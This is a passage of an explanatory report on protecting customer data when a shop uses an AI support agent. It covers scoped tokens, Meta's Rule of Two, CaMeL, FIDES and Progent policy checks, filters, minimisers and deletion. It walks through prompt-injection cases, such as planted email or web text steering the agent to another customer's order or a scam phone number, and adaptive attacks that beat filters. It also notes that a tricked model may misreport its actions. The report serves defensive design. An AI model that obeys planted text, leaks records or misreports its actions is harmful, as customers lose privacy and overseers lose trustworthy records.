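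Testing a path once is weak evidence of whether an attack works, because the same email can lead the model to different tool calls. If an attack works in 2% of runs, ten tests would show no successful attack 82% of the time (0.98 to the power of 10), and the shop would need 149 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Even if the attack failed in all 149, that result would apply only to the wording and model version the shop had tested.

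The shop also cannot see most of what happens inside its vendors. A customer of Drift could have drawn a correct arrow from its CRM to the chat agent without knowing how Salesloft stored the tokens of hundreds of companies. Klue's clients could not have mapped the credential that Klue had forgotten. Neither program would have helped these customers, because SCAN-MCP needs a server's source code, and Lin and colleagues leave out data that passes between components working on the user's behalf.

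A data-processing contract can list the subcontractors the shop's vendor uses, but it usually doesn't list which internal systems can read the tokens. The shop can ask for a diagram of those systems. If the vendor refuses, the shop should rank the connection as though an attacker inside the vendor could do everything the token permits.

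## Which limits on access and data flow prevent leaks, and at what cost?

The shop's map lists the paths it needs to close. It can close some of them in the CRM by issuing tokens with fewer permissions, which helps whether an attacker has stolen a token or tricked the model. Closing the rest depends on how the agent handles text from outsiders, and the strictest defences there also block a good deal of legitimate work.

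### Tokens that permit less

The shop could have its login system issue a new token for each case, valid only for that customer and that job, instead of giving the agent one token for all customers. While the agent worked on Carl's email, the CRM would refuse a request for customer 311, whatever the model had read. If Drift's clients had issued tokens for one sales lead at a time, the thief would have found only tokens for the leads then in progress. But the client has to issue the tokens itself, because if the vendor held a master credential for creating them, a thief could steal that instead.

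Narrow scopes limit the kinds of records a token can reach. If the stolen Drift tokens had lacked permission to read support cases, they could not have exposed the passwords in those cases. Short lifetimes limit how long a credential is useful, unless a long-lived refresh token can renew it. If Klue had set its test credential to expire with the trial, the attacker could not have used it months or years later.

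Some servers pass the token they receive straight to the service behind them. With token exchange, an extension of OAuth, the server instead sends the incoming token to the login system and gets back a new one that works only for that service. The new token can identify both the customer and the agent acting for them to the CRM. If WorkOS's sales tool had required exchanging an employee's token before each lookup, the intruder could not have retrieved records with the development credential alone.

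The API should make the final check, because the model can be wrong about who is asking. If McHire's API had compared each lead_id with the account requesting it, Carroll and Curry would have seen only the test restaurant's applications. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise notes that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there.

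The evidence for these measures comes from how the breaches happened, not from trials, and the measures take work to run. The Frontier Model Forum notes that granting a permission for one task and revoking it afterwards is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. It also says that OAuth and similar systems are designed for predictable software acting for a single known user. The shop agent chooses its own steps and often works for someone who has only sent an email.

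### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions for a leak into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should do at most two of these things in one session:

- process untrustworthy input
- access sensitive systems or private data
- change something or communicate with the outside

The last ability is broader than Willison's outward channel, so the rule also covers planted text that triggers a refund. If an agent needs all three abilities, Meta says it should run only under supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check.

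Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, which could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The shop can't choose who writes to it, and an agent without customer data could do little more than explain the returns policy, so the remaining option is to control what the agent sends.

The shop might also split the work between two sessions, each with a fresh context. The first would read the email and fill in a form with an order number and a choice of "late", "damaged" or "return". The second would receive only the form, look up the order and reply. A free-text box on the form would undo this protection, because planted text could pass through it. Even without one, the second session would have to check whose order it is.

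### Permitted destinations

Meta suggests that an agent open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, and none that it has constructed itself. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar measure, in which the agent automatically fetches only pages that are already publicly indexed. A web address containing Ana's phone number would not be in any index, but her parcel's tracking page probably wouldn't be either, so the shop would need a list of its three carriers and a strict pattern for tracking numbers.

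Such lists are weaker for email, because if a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send data out in a plausible message (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. Carl's inbox is such a destination whenever he has a case open.

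### Asking a person

An employee could read every draft before it goes out. At 500 cases a day and 20 seconds a draft, that would take nearly three hours a day. If one email in 5,000 were hostile, the employee would approve harmless drafts for an average of ten days between attacks. The employee might then miss the reply to the hostile email, because a phone number looks the same whether it belongs to Carl or to Ana. The employee would need to see which record the number came from.

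The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may click through approval requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. Attackers can also write their text to mislead the reviewer. Approval is therefore more useful for rare and serious actions, such as a large refund or a message to a new address, than for routine replies.

### How labels stop a hostile email

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent's work between two models. One plans the work and can call tools but never receives text from outsiders. The other, the quarantined model, processes that text but has no tools. This protects the plan, but planted text can still change the values the quarantined model returns, such as an order number or an address.

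The CaMeL system (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also tracks those values. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the process. The planning model turns the trusted request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores each value with tags. Before every tool call, it runs a policy, an ordinary function that examines the call, its arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

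This kind of tracking is called information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the labels precisely for their own system, FIDES. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the system combines two values, the result gets the stricter label:

```
readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
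x and y together are trusted only if both are trusted
```

One policy permits a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. Another permits sending data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. A designer can relax the first policy so that the choice of tool and the recipient must still be trusted, but the message may draw on untrusted text. The shop would need that exception because every reply to a customer depends on what the customer wrote.

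Suppose Carl emails about his own order, 5530. His message also tells the agent to treat the order number as 5512, which is Ana's, and to include the phone number of customer 311. Before anything opens the email, the planning model has written this program for a delivery question:

```
email  = read_inbox(case=88)
number = quarantined_model("Which order is this about?", email)
order  = read_orders(number)
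reply  = quarantined_model("Write a status update", email, order)
send_email(to=address_on_file(case=88), body=reply)
```

The planted text fools the quarantined model, which returns 5512:

| Step | Value | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Carl's message | No | Shop, Carl |
| Extract the order number | 5512 | No | Shop, Carl |
| Look up the order | Ana's order | No | Shop |
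| Write the reply | The status of Ana's parcel | No | Shop |
| Send the reply to Carl | Denied | | |

Ana's order comes from the CRM with two permitted readers, the shop and Ana. Because the lookup used a number from Carl's email, the result keeps only the reader permitted for both the order and the email, which is the shop. Carl is not a permitted reader, so the policy blocks the reply to him. The request for customer 311 has no effect, because the program contains no call to read_customer and the quarantined model cannot make one. If Carl had asked only about his own order, he would have been a permitted reader of every value, and the reply would have gone out.

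A fixed program suits a simple question, but here only the carrier's page showed that the agent needed Ana's address. A CaMeL program would need a branch for that case. FIDES lets the planner choose one step at a time, while hiding untrusted results behind variable names. If the next step depends on a hidden result, the planner can have the quarantined model pick from a short list, such as "in transit", "incomplete address" or "lost". A hostile page could then cause the wrong choice, but it could not give the planner a new instruction.

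### What labels cost

Most tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark with planted attacks and 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack applications. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. None of the attacks CaMeL was built to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge.

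Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. After they removed misjudged cases, 152 attacks had succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. None succeeded against an ordinary agent with label checks either, so the checks provided the security. What FIDES added was the ability to get more work done under those checks, at least outside travel. These are the shares of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

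| Application | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average across the four applications, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Some of that loss was intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up its variables, and using the stronger o1 model raised FIDES's score on travel from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so the loss would probably be smaller with a current one.

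Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This made the test easier than real use in one respect, because a shop labelling its own data doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

Labels also miss information that leaks through the agent's behaviour. If the agent opens a carrier's complaint page only for customers with a history of complaints, the carrier learns something about Ana from the visit, even though the request contains none of her data. FIDES does not cover such implicit flows. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system, one of them by triggering an error.

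### Progent's rules on tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent's loop as it is and put a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. A policy names the permitted tools and sets conditions on their arguments. In simplified form, the rules for Carl's case might be:

```
allow read_orders    if order_id = 5530
allow read_customer  if customer_id = 402
allow send_email     if to = Carl's address on file
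```

The checkpoint blocks every call that no rule allows, so a request for customer 311 fails. A company can also add permanent rules that apply to every task and that no later rule can override.

In Progent, a language model writes rules for the agent's calls based on the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Planted text might mislead that model too, so a logic solver compares each proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy permits no additional calls, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, a person has to approve it.

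Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o and approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks on both benchmarks as they did without Progent. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions that would need approval.

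A support desk might need approvals more often. The order number the agent must look up arrives in the same email as any planted text, so a policy written before anyone reads the email cannot include that number. A permanent rule limiting every lookup to the customer in the case could avoid most of these approvals.

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and each task required about 15 times as many model calls. When they disguised the planted instruction as a harmless, authorised step to fool the model that writes the rules, attack success fell further, to 2.6%. The disguise may have made the text less persuasive to the agent, so this is weak evidence that Progent resists a determined attacker. Narisetty and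 colleagues work for a company that builds security tools of this type.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes, according to Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all do, in shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task also involves a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page telling the customer to log in first. The results with GPT-4o were much worse than on AgentDojo:

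| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard2 (filter) | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT (plan with later checks) | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four main models, and Progent completed between 3% and 25%. A low attack rate means little if an agent completes almost no tasks. However, Li and colleagues designed every task so that a fixed plan would fail, and they instructed the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which is how several of these systems are supposed to handle unexpected situations.

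The shop's work falls between the two benchmarks. Most of its messages are about late parcels, returns and damaged goods, so it could write and check a program for each, with branches for common problems such as a missing flat number. Staff could answer the rest. The shop would lose some of the flexibility it bought an agent for, but far less than one would expect from the zero in the table.

Newer systems try to reduce the loss. *ToolFence* (2026) keeps the ordinary agent loop and checks where each sensitive argument came from, so it can catch an attacker who changes the recipient but not the tool. It reports near-zero attack success on AgentDojo and much less delay than CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers planted text that passes from one agent to another.

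Some agents have no API to call, so they click through a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for these agents by having the planner write out every foreseeable branch. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of computer use. Attackers could not add steps to the plan, but they could steer the agent down a bad branch, for example with an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice.

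Lahjouji and Colaco advise developers who can adopt only one advanced protection to choose information-flow control. It is the only mechanism they surveyed that covers both leaks from combining separate pieces of data and inferences drawn across a session. This advice suits a company with predictable work better than one that wants a general assistant.

### Filters and training against a persistent attacker

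A filter that looks for hostile text doesn't require a fixed plan, and neither does safety training that teaches the model to ignore such text. In Li and colleagues' test, Meta SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injection, completed 55% of the tasks and let 9% of the attacks through. This was arguably the best balance of any defence they tried.

That balance depends on the attacker not adapting. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, including PIGuard and Meta SecAlign, with methods that tried a text, measured how well it worked and improved it. The attack success rates originally reported were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For Meta SecAlign, the rate rose from 2% to 96% on AgentDojo. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences. On a selected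 set of scenarios, they collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

The attackers had large computing budgets and, for some filters, could see the filter's confidence score. A stranger emailing the shop cannot see that score, but could download a public filter and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

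Their 12 defences did not include CaMeL, FIDES or Progent. Those systems should be harder to defeat by rewording, because a label check does not depend on how persuasive the text is. An attacker would have to cause harm through actions that the policy allows, or corrupt the labels or rules. But as Narisetty and colleagues point out, confidence in these systems also comes mainly from the same kind of fixed tests that made the earlier defences look strong.

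Models have improved since then. In *AutoDojo* (2026), fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. Adding the PIGuard filter cut that to zero, but attacks that adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The filter also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%.

*AutoDojo* also found that vague requests made agents easier to attack. On banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the user fully specified the request. "Tell the customer where order 5512 is" is therefore safer than "deal with this email", and takes no extra effort to write.

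Repeated attempts also help attackers against trained models. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred, so some situations evidently resist many attempts while others fail early.

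### Detecting a theft and stopping it

The shop agent handles 500 cases a day and reads about 500 customer records. An alarm set at 1,000 records a day would go off after a thief had copied at most 0.5% of the 200,000 profiles. A script might copy the rest before anyone saw the alarm, so the CRM should also refuse further requests for the rest of the day. The thief would then need at least 200 days to copy the database. WorkOS's sales tool had no such limit.

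A patient thief could stay below the threshold, and planted text that extracts one record at a time would never reach it. To catch those cases, the shop has to check whether each record the agent read belongs to the customer in the case. It can't do that if the log names only "shop-agent". If the token identifies the case, the CRM's log can show that somebody read Ana's record while the agent was answering Carl.

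The monitor that Tran-Truong and colleagues built records why it denied each action, such as a wrong user, a purpose outside the task or a destination not on the list. If the shop sees several denials in one case, it can infer that someone may be testing its agent, even though no data has left.

Their system also handles revocation when one agent delegates work to others. Each agent can pass on only permissions it holds, and cancelling a permission cancels every permission derived from it. Otherwise a queued helper agent might start running and send an email hours after the shop had cancelled the task.

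A revoked token may keep working until it expires, because some APIs check that a token is genuine and unexpired but not whether the issuer has revoked it. This delay is short if tokens last five minutes, but a token that lasts a day may give a thief time to finish the theft. The shop should also practise revoking its vendors' tokens, since it may have to do so at night during a theft.

### What gets past these defences

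All these systems enforce the policy they are given, and Tran-Truong and colleagues state that their system cannot fix a policy that permits too much. In 90 simulated multi-turn conversations, the system reduced the share that leaked data from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed every task.

Wrong labels are as dangerous as wrong rules. A company that marked everything in its CRM as trusted would have let through ForcedLeak's instructions, which a stranger had typed into a web form. Narisetty and colleagues describe a user who pastes a stranger's text into a request, and the system treats that text as the user's own words. They add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted.

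FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so a poisoned description could mislead its planner. A policy on who may read the data might still stop a customer record from going to the poisoned tool's owner. That policy would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the shop would have listed its email service as a permitted destination. None of the controls inside the agent would stop a thief who steals a token and uses it to access the CRM directly, as in the Drift case.

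Planted text can also do harm without an unauthorised tool call. A hostile tracking page might lead the quarantined model to write that Ana must ring a phone number to release her parcel. The reply goes to the right customer and contains only data she may read, so the label check passes it. If Ana rings the number, she may give the attacker her details.

The label check can also allow over-sharing. If the policy lets the carrier read Ana's customer record, the check lets the agent send all of it. FIDES can label each field separately, but someone still has to decide which fields the carrier needs.

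## How can agents and pipelines be made to collect and keep less?

When the shop builds the tool, it can decide which fields the carrier needs. A field that no tool returns needs no label or check, and it cannot reach the inference provider, the transcript or a malicious tool. Where tools return too much, software can trim what the agent sends in each call, and the shop can delete the remaining data after the case.

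### Tools that return less

The shop's read_customer returns 40 fields, and a delivery case needs six. A narrower tool would leave the model little to over-collect:

```
Call:    read_delivery_details(case=91)
Result:  name, street, house number, flat number, postcode, city
```

The server looks up which customer the case belongs to, so the model cannot request another customer's data. This takes programming work because returns and damaged goods each need their own tool. Unusual questions still have to go to an employee. The PrivacySkills tests showed that where the agent can still choose between sources, labels rating each source's intrusiveness help if the prompt also includes an instruction to protect privacy.

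A supplier's server may return whole records, and the shop cannot change what it sends. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published in November 2025, describes a way to filter those records by having the agent write a short program that calls the tools. The results stay where the program runs, and the model receives only what the program prints, such as five rows of a 10,000-row spreadsheet. But a model that requests whole records may also print them in full, so the shop would do better to set the list of fields itself. Running code written by an agent also requires an isolated environment, resource limits and monitoring.

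### A separate minimiser

When nobody can list in advance which fields an agent should share, a second model can choose them. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design for a personal assistant that holds a lot of data about its user and talks to outsiders, such as a restaurant's booking system. One model, the minimiser, reads the user's task and profile and picks the fields that are appropriate to share. The model that talks to the restaurant receives only those fields, and nothing the restaurant writes reaches the minimiser.

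In one attack, an outsider announces an alien invasion and demands the user's age to save the Earth. The story may deceive the model that talks to the outsider, but that model can't reveal the age because it doesn't have it. If an honest outsider, such as a doctor, needs more information, the assistant asks the user to approve sharing it.

The researchers tested the design on 20 invented people with 26 profile fields each. Protection is the share of private data that the agent withheld, and usefulness is the share of appropriate data that it provided:

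| Model | Protection under attack, ordinary agent | Protection under attack, with minimiser | Usefulness without attack, ordinary agent | Usefulness without attack, with minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45% | 97% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini Pro | 38% | 92% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 87% | 80% | 79% |
| Mistral Large | 35% | 91% | 87% | 83% |

Gemini Ultra also generated the labels for what was appropriate to share, which probably inflates its own scores. These results come from multiple-choice questions about the clearer cases. With open-ended questions and all the fields, Gemini Ultra's protection under attack was 84%, partly because an agent can guess a name from an email address.

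The minimiser also needs a precise task description. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only a general area, such as "health", instead of the specific task, average protection without an attack fell from 97% to 69%.

AirGapAgent assumes that whoever sets the task can be trusted. At the shop, Carl's email sets the task, so the minimiser should not read it. The minimiser could instead receive only a category, such as "late parcel", and release the order and address for that case. Requests for more data would go to an employee, because Carl would approve his own.

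*Minim* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a small local minimiser for agents that work through a screen. It scores each element of a page from 0 to 10 on how sensitive it is, and again on how necessary it is to the task. It then removes unnecessary elements, replaces sensitive but necessary values with placeholders, and keeps the rest.

On 662 test cases, it cut the exposure of irrelevant sensitive data to 10% of what the full page would have revealed and kept 95% of the elements the task needed. General models prompted to do the same scoring left between 19% and 31% exposed, and the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, left the most. These figures measure which page elements remained, not whether tasks were completed, and Yu and colleagues did not consider hostile text on the page.

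### Placeholders for names and numbers

An agent can often handle a value without its model receiving it. To copy contact details from a spreadsheet into the CRM, the model only has to specify which column goes where. In Anthropic's version, the MCP client replaces each name, phone number and email address with a placeholder before the data reaches the model. When the model uses the placeholder in another tool call, the client restores the real value. In the reply to Ana, the model could write "Dear [NAME_1]" without receiving her name.

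Restoring placeholders takes care because models sometimes alter them. The system in *PromptGraph* (2026) restores a placeholder only if it matches an entry in the local table and passes further checks. Any placeholder the model has rewritten or invented stays in the text. The shop might then send Ana an email addressed to "[NAME_7]", which is embarrassing but safer than guessing whose name belongs there.

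Personal data is easy to replace in a database, where it sits in known fields, but in an email software has to find it first. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model small enough to run on a company's own computers, which marks names, addresses, account numbers, passwords and other private details. It found 98% of them on a standard benchmark, but the chance of missing something grows with the number of details in a document. If the filter has a 2% chance of missing each one, it will miss at least one in 41% of documents that contain 26 (1 − 0.98^26). OpenAI warns that the filter is not an anonymisation tool.

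Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested pseudonymisation tools on 1,000 invented British documents, each with about 26 values to hide. The best existing tool left at least one whole value visible in 58% of the documents. His own tool did so in 0.2%, but he developed it on documents from the same generator and did not test it on real ones.

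Placeholders can also stop an agent from doing its job. *SlotGuard* (2026) tested four models on 200 tasks. Agents completed 2.5% of the tasks when a generic mark replaced private values, and between 20.5% and 38.5% when the placeholders named the type of data. Replacements that kept the original format, so that a file path still looked like a file path, preserved much more of what the agents needed.

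Partial masking leaves clues too. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose customer lookup also returned a second customer, with details masked. Thirteen agents took the intended route in 743 of 1,131 conversations, and in those they never changed the wrong account or revealed a full value. But they named the other customer's street in 532 of the 680 conversations where the researchers measured this. Naming the street, even when asking users to confirm their own address, can reveal where the other customer lives.

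### Searching for the least disclosure

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) introduces a search that finds, for each message, how much private detail a user can leave out before the answer gets worse. The search can delete each detail, make it vaguer ("a city in the US" for "New York") or keep it.

The search first tests each detail on its own and keeps it unchanged if both deleting it and making it vaguer spoil the answer. It then starts from the most protective version of the message and restores a little at a time, trying more private versions first, until the answer is good enough. The order of the search matters because each remaining detail can be kept, made vaguer or deleted, so a message with ten such details has 59,049 possible versions. The search uses a small model trained on privacy judgements to determine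 which of two versions reveals less.

The researchers ran the search on 533 messages with nine models. For open-ended requests, GPT-4o judged whether the answer was still as good as the original. These are some of the results for those requests:

| Model that answers | Details deleted | Made vaguer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
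| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

Stronger models needed fewer of the details, perhaps because they fill gaps better. This weakens the argument that a capable model needs the full record. But when asked to predict which details they could do without, the models mostly kept too much, and they tended to make a detail vaguer when they could have deleted it.

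That choice affects what an attacker can recover. From the remaining text, two other models correctly guessed 6% to 15% of the details that had been made vaguer, depending on the dataset, and 3% to 8% of those that had been deleted.

The search is useful for measurement but would not protect a live conversation. It judges an open-ended answer by comparing it with the answer to the original message, so the model has already received everything in that message. A shop could run the search on invented support cases to learn which fields matter, then build its tools to request only those. However, the study tested only requests to a chatbot. An agent needs the address to deliver a parcel, even if a chatbot could write a good email about the parcel without it.

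### Rewriting the tool call

By the time the agent writes a tool call, the data is already in its context, but software can still trim what the tool receives. Li and Xu built *ToolMinimize* to do this after measuring how much agents send. They gave three models 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office, and recorded how many tool calls contained sensitive data the tool did not need:

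| Model | Ordinary prompt | With privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

When the user wanted to ask a manager for a day off, all three models mentioned "severe anxiety and panic attacks" in the email. The models date from 2024 and the researchers chose requests full of personal details, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents in ordinary use. ToolPrivacyBench found over-sharing in newer models too, though it counted individual facts instead of calls.

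The software sits between the agent and its tools. It finds the sensitive items in a call, scores them, works out which ones the tool needs and rewrites the rest. The score adds up three factors for every item:

```
privacy cost = sum of (sensitivity × exposure × unnecessary)
```

Sensitivity runs from 1 for faint hints to 4 for health, financial and identifying data. Exposure depends on who runs the tool: 0.2 for the user's own device, 0.5 for the same provider, 0.8 for an outside company under a data-processing contract and 1.0 for one without. The last factor is 0 if the tool needs the field at that level of detail and 1 if it doesn't.

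Suppose a user asks about the weather near their oncologist. The agent sends the location "Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, 1275 York Ave, NY 10065" to a weather service with no contract. The hospital's name suggests a diagnosis and scores 4, while the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. The software changes the location to "New York, NY". The total falls to 0 because a weather service needs the city, and the forecast should be just as useful.

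The software has four ways to rewrite a value:

| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes an optional field | Ana's phone number disappears from the carrier's form |
| Generalisation | Uses a broader value | A street address becomes a city |
| Substitution | Inserts an invented value in the right format | An email address becomes user@example.com |
| Truncation | Shortens a value | A nine-digit US postcode keeps its first five digits |

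Substitution could cause trouble for the shop. If the carrier emails customers about delivery times, its message to Ana would go to the invented address.

The rewriting cut the privacy cost by 81.2% to 92.0% on 307 live tool calls from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. It added a median delay of under two milliseconds. The reduction was 79.0% on tools from 25 public MCP servers, whose developers had not marked which details were necessary.

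These percentages cover only the items that the software detected. It found 43% to 70% of sensitive items, depending on the category, and did worst on direct identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses. If it removes nine tenths of the direct identifiers it finds, more than 60% of all direct identifiers still get through. Adding a language tool raised the share of direct identifiers found to 74% and added 26 milliseconds to each call.

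The basic version also treats everything in a required field as necessary. It gave a penalty of 0 to sharing an email that mentioned a recent job loss, because the tool needed the email's body. An optional step asks GPT-4o whether each detail in such a field serves the task, which raised the reduction to between 85.1% and 95.6%. This step adds about 0.8 seconds per call, and it sends the text to another company unless the shop runs the judging model itself.

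All the rewritten calls were valid in form, but a valid call can still be useless. Li and Xu ran 20 tasks on simulated tools, and four failed because the software had deleted the address from a request for directions. It could likewise delete the flat number from a correction sent to the shop's carrier. Li and Xu estimate that a developer needs 5 to 15 minutes per tool to mark the necessary details, which seems worthwhile to prevent such failures.

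Information-flow control would allow or block each of these calls as a whole, whereas rewriting lets a trimmed version through. But rewriting is a weaker defence against an attacker. Li and Xu tried ten ways of disguising data, and data split across several fields still got past the software.

### Deleting every copy

After the case, the shop no longer needs most of what it collected. The earlier arithmetic showed how much a 30-day limit on transcripts would save, but the limit has to reach the other copies too:

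| Copy of Ana's complaint | What the shop has to arrange |
|---|---|
| Transcript | An expiry date, set when the case ends |
| Search index | A customer number on every passage, so that a deletion can find the text and its embedding |
| Agent's memory | Lessons stored without her name |
| Backups | A list of deletions to repeat after restoring old data |
| Agent vendor and inference provider | Agreed retention periods and a way to request deletion |
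| Carrier | A request to the carrier, which keeps its own records |

Vendors may keep data longer than the shop expects. Kochar and colleagues found in October 2026 that several "temporary" chat modes store conversations for 24 hours at Perplexity, 72 hours for Google's Gemini and 30 days for Anthropic's Claude. Google also keeps prompts and answers sent through its Gemini API for 55 days to look for abuse. If the shop used that service and deleted its own transcripts after 30 days, Google could still hold Ana's email for more than three weeks afterward. OpenAI may keep deleted chats beyond its usual 30 days when the law requires it.

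The shop can test whether its deletion works by inventing a customer whose complaint contains an unusual phrase. After deleting the customer's data, it can search the index, memory and logs for the phrase and ask the agent about the case. This test would miss copies held by the vendor, so the shop has to rely on the contract for those.

The shop can reduce later problems by masking personal details in text before indexing it. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a government agency's support assistant that searches old tickets. The developers made 64,701 replacements across 81% of the tickets, and the assistant's answers improved because the model stopped copying details from other people's cases. But in a later test, the assistant reproduced a technician's full name, because the developers' list of details to mask covered usernames but missed full names in email headers and signatures.

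### Logs that do not repeat the data

A log that names the fields without their values can still show where the data went:

```
10:14:02  case 91  read_delivery_details  customer 311  fields: name, address
10:14:09  case 91  report_problem         customer 311  fields: address  to: carrier
```

If the carrier later reports a breach, the shop can see from these two lines that the carrier had Ana's address. The software that runs the tools should write the log, because a model that someone has tricked may misreport what it did. The log should be stored where the agent cannot change it.

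Investigators sometimes need to know whether a particular phone number left the system. The shop could store a keyed hash of each value sent, a code computed from the value and a secret key. To check a number, it would recompute the code and look for a match. It would have to guard the key, since a thief who had both the key and the stored hashes could recover the phone numbers by trying every possible one.

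A transcript can still be useful as evidence after personal details are masked. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tested a method for working out which of several agents wrote each part of a conversation. Replacing names, emails and phone numbers with placeholders barely changed the method's accuracy in most of the nine settings. A masked transcript can therefore help to assign responsibility, but it would not reveal whose data leaked.

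### What users can control

Kochar and colleagues propose letting people control whether an agent is present, what it collects, how a company uses and shares the data, whether the agent stays after finishing its task, and which decisions it may make alone.

They compared this with the documented settings of 30 AI products from 18 companies. Of the 29 products where the option was applicable, only 14 let users opt out of having their data sold or shared for advertising. Seven of 29 let users opt out of analytics or product improvement, and 6 of 30 let them opt out of review by company staff. Only 40% of the settings had a stated default. The researchers read the documentation and did not check whether the controls worked.

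They also built eight prototypes to test whether a user's privacy preference can be passed along with the data. In one, a travel planner sends the preference to every agent and MCP server it calls. The server then does not save the trip to the user's profile, but the user still gets the same itinerary. In another, an agent researches a phone at eight technology publishers. The publishers that honour the preference stop logging, but the model provider's log stays much the same. MCP has no standard field for privacy preferences, so the researchers had to put them in a general-purpose one.

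Users can more easily verify that a preference is followed on their own computer than on a company's servers, where they have to trust that the company deleted the data. These controls also belong to the person who runs the agent. Ana only wrote an email, so she has no settings page for the shop's agent and may not know that an agent answered her. The shop has to choose protective defaults for her and pass on any objection she makes, such as an objection to marketing.

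### What it costs to collect less

The loss of accuracy comes partly from mistakes in deciding what to hide. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) reports experiments with agents that operate a phone from screenshots. The agents did worse than with full information even when the masking was meant to cover only private data that the task did not need. The detection software had missed some private items and covered others that the agents needed.

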